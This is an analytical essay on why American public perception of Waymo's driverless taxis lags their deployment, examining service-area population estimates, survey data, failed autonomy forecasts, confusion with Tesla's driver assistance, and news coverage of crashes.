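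Yet respondents overall felt slightly safer around the cars than in the first survey. Two years of uneventful encounters may have outweighed one terrible story from another state. People may also be bad at judging how much a news story changed their minds.

Good information doesn't seem to change minds automatically either. JD Power reported in June 2026 that more Americans understood what full automation was, but that their confidence in it had stalled. This doesn't show how people would respond to crash statistics, since someone can learn that a Waymo has no driver without hearing how often it crashes.

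A randomized experiment would be a much better test. Researchers could show one group Waymo's crash record, show another a report about the cars that drove into closed freeway lanes, and show a third nothing. Chance would decide who saw what, so enthusiasts would be spread evenly across the groups.

Each group would need about 1,400 people to reliably detect a rise from 32% to 37% in the share who want to ride. An ordinary poll of 1,100 people, split in half, could reliably detect only a difference of about eight points. The researchers should also question everyone again a few weeks later, because people who are impressed by a statistic when they read it may have forgotten it by the next time they need a taxi.

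## Proposed explanations: why perception might trail deployment

Few Americans have ridden in a driverless taxi, and many don't know whether any operate in their state. Most also think a car driven by an average person is safer. People usually give five reasons for this: the cars run in only a few places, the service grew faster than people's knowledge of it, earlier promises were not kept, people confuse driverless taxis with driver assistance, and reporters cover crashes rather than ordinary rides.

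Waymo's limited territory explains the low ridership almost by itself. The beliefs about safety are harder to account for.

### Few people live inside a service area

If geography is the main cause, riders should be rare nationally but common where Waymo operates.

About 77 million people, or 22% of Americans, live in Waymo's 15 metropolitan areas. Far fewer live where its cars will pick them up. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) acknowledged that Waymo's critics often point this out.

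Waymo doesn't publish how many people live in its zones, but multiplying each zone's area by its population density gives a rough estimate. The areas below are Herger's for September 1, and the populations come from Census Bureau estimates for July 2025. Most of the densities are averages for the central city, but the Phoenix, Bay Area and Miami zones each cover several cities, so their densities are blends. The size of the Las Vegas zone and the density of the territory Waymo added in October are guesses.

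| Area | Metropolitan population (millions) | Zone (square miles) | Assumed people per square mile | People inside (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 6.6 | 330 | 7,300 | 2.41 |
| Phoenix | 5.2 | 350 | 3,500 | 1.23 |
| Los Angeles | 12.8 | 120 | 8,200 | 0.98 |
| Miami | 6.4 | 100 | 9,000 | 0.90 |
| Austin | 2.6 | 150 | 3,100 | 0.47 |
| Atlanta | 6.5 | 100 | 3,900 | 0.39 |
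| Denver | 3.1 | 60 | 4,800 | 0.29 |
| Las Vegas | 2.4 | 50 | 4,800 | 0.24 |
| San Diego | 3.3 | 50 | 4,300 | 0.22 |
| Dallas | 8.5 | 50 | 3,900 | 0.20 |
| Houston | 7.9 | 50 | 3,700 | 0.19 |
| San Antonio | 2.8 | 60 | 3,100 | 0.19 |
| Orlando | 3.0 | 60 | 3,000 | 0.18 |
| Tampa | 3.4 | 50 | 3,600 | 0.18 |
| Nashville | 2.2 | 60 | 1,500 | 0.09 |
| Territory added in October | | 250 | 5,000 | 1.25 |
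| Total | 76.7 | 1,890 | | 9.4 |

The total is 2.8% of the country's 342 million people. It is probably too low, because Waymo tends to start in the crowded parts of a city, while Nashville's average density includes a lot of sparsely populated land. If the zones were 50% denser than in the table, about 14 million people, or 4% of the country, would live inside one. So roughly 3% to 4% of Americans live where a Waymo could pick them up at home.

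That limits how high national ridership can be. In a USC survey, 28% of Los Angeles County residents said they had used Uber or Lyft in the past year. If residents of every Waymo zone used Waymo at that rate, those riders would make up about 1% of the country's population. Visitors and commuters would add to this, but the national figure would probably be no more than a few percent.

Figures from Los Angeles also suggest that people ride when they can. About 5% of the county's residents had used a driverless service, but Waymo's service zone then held only 10% to 15% of the county's population. If half of the users lived inside the zone, between one in six and one in four of its residents had ridden within a year. That half is a guess, because nobody has published data on where Waymo's riders live.

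Some people who don't yet ride with Waymo want to. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that tens of thousands had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa when the company began gradually admitting riders. In October, Waymo reported "hundreds of thousands of riders" so far this year in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. It had only dozens of cars in each city, so it was probably counting rides rather than individual people.

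Geography is a weaker explanation for what people believe about safety, because someone in Ohio can read a crash study as easily as someone in Phoenix. Still, people in Ohio may not have read one because they live too far away to hail a Waymo.

### The service outgrew people's impressions of it

Someone whose impression of Waymo's weekly ridership dates from the summer of 2024 would now underestimate it by a factor of perhaps five to ten. In February 2025 the company served three areas and gave about 200,000 rides a week. A year later it served ten, according to *Waymo robotaxis are now operating in 10 US cities*. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* noted that Waymo listed another 21 cities as "Up Next", including New York and London.

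Waymo's service area has also grown quickly. Electrek's *Waymo expands robotaxi coverage more than 20%* put it at more than 1,400 square miles in May, larger than Rhode Island, and it has grown since. Even a regular customer's knowledge of the area could be out of date. In Nashville, Lambert reported, riders couldn't get to the zoo until the May expansion.

If perception trails deployment because Waymo is expanding quickly, people should consistently underestimate the size of its service. They should also know less about it in places that Waymo entered recently.

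The regional answers to YouGov's May poll allow a rough test of the second prediction. At most 81% of people in Waymo's western states knew about the service, compared with at most 56% in its southern states. Waymo has carried passengers in Arizona and California for years, but it entered all of its southern cities after the start of 2025.

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The West also has more of the cars, so people there are more likely to notice them regardless of when they arrived. And Texas and Florida are large enough that someone can live hundreds of miles from the nearest Waymo in their state.

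The first prediction remains untested, because no pollster seems to have asked people how many rides the service gives. The speed of Waymo's growth also doesn't explain beliefs about safety well. Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers has stayed about the same as the service has grown, so a person who learned about it two years ago would still be right.

If this explanation is correct, the gap between public perception and deployment should start to close, because ridership has grown only modestly since the spring, giving people time to catch up.

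### A decade of failed forecasts

Driverless cars have missed a lot of deadlines. These are some of the best-known forecasts from 2015 to 2019:

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Elon Musk expected Tesla to reach complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla drivers still had to watch the road at the end of 2017 |
| August 2016 | Ford promised cars with no steering wheel or pedals in a ride-hailing service by 2021 | Ford never launched the service, and its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
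| September 2016 | Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expected self-driving cars to provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
| November 2017 | General Motors planned a robotaxi service in large cities in 2019 | Cruise first opened driverless rides to the public in 2022 |
| March 2018 | Waymo planned to add up to 20,000 Jaguars in about two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo has fewer than 4,500 cars and gives fewer than 100,000 rides a day |
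| April 2019 | Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla's Robotaxi service began in 2025, with an employee in each car |

Yglesias blamed promises like these for the widespread feeling that driverless cars would always be ten years away. His guess is plausible, because people who have heard enough failed predictions may ignore one that comes true.

If that happened here, the public's expectations should have fallen as the deadlines passed, but in Gallup's polls they rose. In 2018, when Ford, Lyft and General Motors could all still have met their dates, 19% of Americans expected driverless cars to be in common use within five years. By 2025, after every forecast in the table had failed, 31% did. In Motional's 2021 survey, half of respondents still expected driverless vehicles in their own communities within five years.

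Most people were more skeptical than the executives before the promises failed, and they were right. Their caution doesn't seem to have come from those failures.

Broken promises could still have reduced trust in ways these surveys don't measure. Someone who remembers Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis might reasonably discount anything a car company publishes, including Waymo's crash figures. But nobody seems to have asked whether people remember the old forecasts, or whether those who remember them trust Waymo less.

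### "Self-driving" can mean a Tesla

Confusion between driverless taxis and driver assistance could distort public opinion. People who have ridden in a friend's Tesla may think they have already tried a driverless car, and people who have read about Tesla crashes may blame Waymo's technology for them.

The confusion is well documented. In 2019, IIHS gave about 2,000 drivers the names of five driver assistance systems, without telling them what the systems could do, and asked what would be safe while using them. For Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than a third thought so for any of the other four. All five systems needed a human to watch the road, so the name seems to explain much of the difference. In a 2018 AAA survey, 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to be able to drive the car by themselves.

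People may understand the terms better now. But when JD Power tested vehicle owners this April, 42% still failed to identify full automation correctly.

Some researchers also treat cars that need human supervision as self-driving. A Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in 2016, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the crash as the first recorded death involving "a self-driving car", though the owner was supposed to be supervising the car. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included Tesla crashes in its statistical analysis of autonomous vehicles but excluded them from a later manual risk assessment, because a human had been responsible for supervising the Tesla in every case.

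If specialists confuse Teslas with driverless cars, survey respondents surely do too. That would help explain why 10% of adults told Gallup they had ridden in a driverless car, although Waymo hadn't given enough rides for that to be plausible. The 81% who have heard of driverless taxis may include some people who were thinking of Teslas.

There is much less evidence that confusion causes distrust. Most Los Angeles residents were skeptical even when USC's researchers asked about Waymo by name. A pollster could test this by asking half of a sample about "self-driving cars" and the other half about "Waymo's driverless taxis". If the second group rated the cars much safer, Tesla's naming would explain a good part of the distrust.

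### Crashes make news and ordinary rides don't

A reporter can write about a Waymo that hits a cyclist, but hardly anyone would read about one that took a passenger to work without incident. People who know the cars only from the news could therefore get an accurate account of every crash and still misjudge how often crashes happen.

The impression could get worse even as the cars get safer, because the number of crashes depends on two things:

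expected crashes = miles driven × crashes per mile

According to figures from Teoh and colleagues, Waymo drove about 39 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. At its long-run rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that would mean about 26 injury crashes, or one every two weeks. At November's pace of 6 million miles a week, the same rate would produce about 209 a year, or four a week. Even if Waymo halved its crash rate, there would be two a week, and reporters who covered every one would write four times as many stories as in 2024.

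Reporters don't cover every crash, and Abraham and colleagues' results suggest that coverage has not simply risen with mileage. They studied 75 incidents from 2014 to early 2025 in the AI Incident Database, which collects media reports of AI failures. Those incidents had 565 reports in total, about seven and a half each, and more than half of the months had no incidents.

Abraham and colleagues then compared this record with the collisions that companies must report to California. The correlation was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Allowing for delays in reporting raised it to 0.20 at most. So someone who relied on the news would have had almost no idea whether collisions were becoming more or less common.

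The comparison is a little unfair to reporters. The database includes Teslas and crashes in other states, while California's reports include every collision, however minor, so the two would not match closely even if news coverage were perfect.

Between late 2020 and late 2024, incidents in the database stayed about level while California mileage grew. The number per million miles fell slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Abraham and colleagues also found that surges of media attention didn't last. After the Tesla death in 2016 and the Uber death in 2018, their measure of risk, based on reported incidents, returned to normal within six to twelve months.

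None of this compares stories about failures with stories about routine service, and no published study seems to do so. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Only ten dealt with autonomous vehicles, and only about eight analyzed news coverage. Biały and colleagues accept that media narratives shape attitudes, but their review offers little evidence about driverless taxis.

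Opinion polls give mixed evidence on whether dramatic crashes change minds. Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence. AAA's surveys suggest the same for Uber, since the share of drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, the month after the crash. But the share had fallen from 78% to 63% during 2017, so it could change by more than 10 points without a widely publicized death.

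AAA's figures show no similar rise in fear after the Cruise crash. Fear jumped between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but AAA published the 2023 survey seven months before the crash, and the next survey found no further rise. Drivers nationally were already afraid before the crash, though people in San Francisco may have reacted differently.

News is at least a good guide to the worst events. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports through 2024. They assumed, probably safely, that none was missing, because a fatal crash would have attracted so much media attention. A careful reader of the news will hear about nearly every death involving a Waymo, but won't learn how many deaths to expect from human drivers over the same distance.

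### The case that there is little to explain

All five explanations assume that the public is wrong about something. A skeptic could reply that most people know about as much as they need to and that their caution is sensible.

Eight in ten adults have heard of driverless taxis, but many can't say whether their state has them. At least 96% of Americans live where no Waymo could pick them up at home, so they have little reason to learn where a taxi service in another city operates.

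People also have good reason to be wary, because the Cruise case showed that a robotaxi company might hide bad news. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) examines the case in detail. The car began its second maneuver almost immediately, before remote staff had time to assess the situation, and Cruise did not volunteer to regulators that the car had dragged the woman. A review of the company's conduct blamed poor leadership and "an 'us versus them' mentality with regulators", among other things.

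Waymo is a different company with a much better record. But its cars drove into closed freeway lanes this fall after it had installed a fix for the same kind of mistake, and the public still has to rely on Waymo's own account of most of its mileage. A person can understand this and still decide to wait a few years before riding.

Much of the apparent resistance to driverless cars is also a demand for control. Most Americans want more regulation of the cars, and three in four want communities to have a say in how AI is used in transportation. Biały and colleagues found that trust in AI depends on trust in the institutions behind it as well as on how well the technology works. Someone can accept all the findings of the IIHS study and still want their city council to decide whether the taxis can operate there.

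Finally, opinion seems to change after the service arrives, as it did in San Francisco. If people don't change their minds until they see the cars working on their own streets, we should expect national opinion to trail deployment for as long as most of the country has no service.

I find no good answer to most of this. It would be wrong to treat low ridership or low comfort as a sign of ignorance.

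The skeptic's case is weaker for beliefs about safety. Most of YouGov's respondents thought a car driven by an average person was safer to encounter at a crosswalk than a driverless one. Living far from a Waymo or wanting more regulation doesn't make that belief true. The skeptic could say that the question covered every company's cars, or that people shouldn't rely on Waymo's data. Those would be good reasons to decline to choose, as more than a quarter of respondents did, but they are weaker reasons to trust the average driver, especially since IIHS, which does not work for Waymo, also found that Waymo's cars crash less.

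The skeptic's case also leaves open whether people have a rough idea of the size of the service.

### Which explanations have the best evidence

Geography is by far the strongest explanation. Most Americans have had little chance to ride, and although the population figures are rough, doubling them would hardly change that conclusion.

The second explanation is that people confuse driverless taxis with driver assistance. The IIHS survey shows that a name can change what people think a car does. Implausibly many people also say they have ridden in a driverless taxi, which suggests that the confusion affects surveys about taxis too. How this confusion affects trust is still mostly a guess.

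The third explanation, news coverage, is the most natural one for the mistaken beliefs about safety, because people who hear about crashes but not mileage can't work out a crash rate. But nobody has measured the balance of coverage, and changes in AAA's poll results don't match the timing of the famous crashes very closely.

The explanation that Waymo has grown too fast for public perception to keep up ranks fourth, although it could move up quickly. The growth is real, and this explanation predicts the difference between the South and the West, but we lack a survey that asks people how big they think the service is.

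The last explanation is that failed promises about driverless cars made people doubt them. The forecasts did fail badly, but Americans became more hopeful about the cars after the deadlines passed, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.
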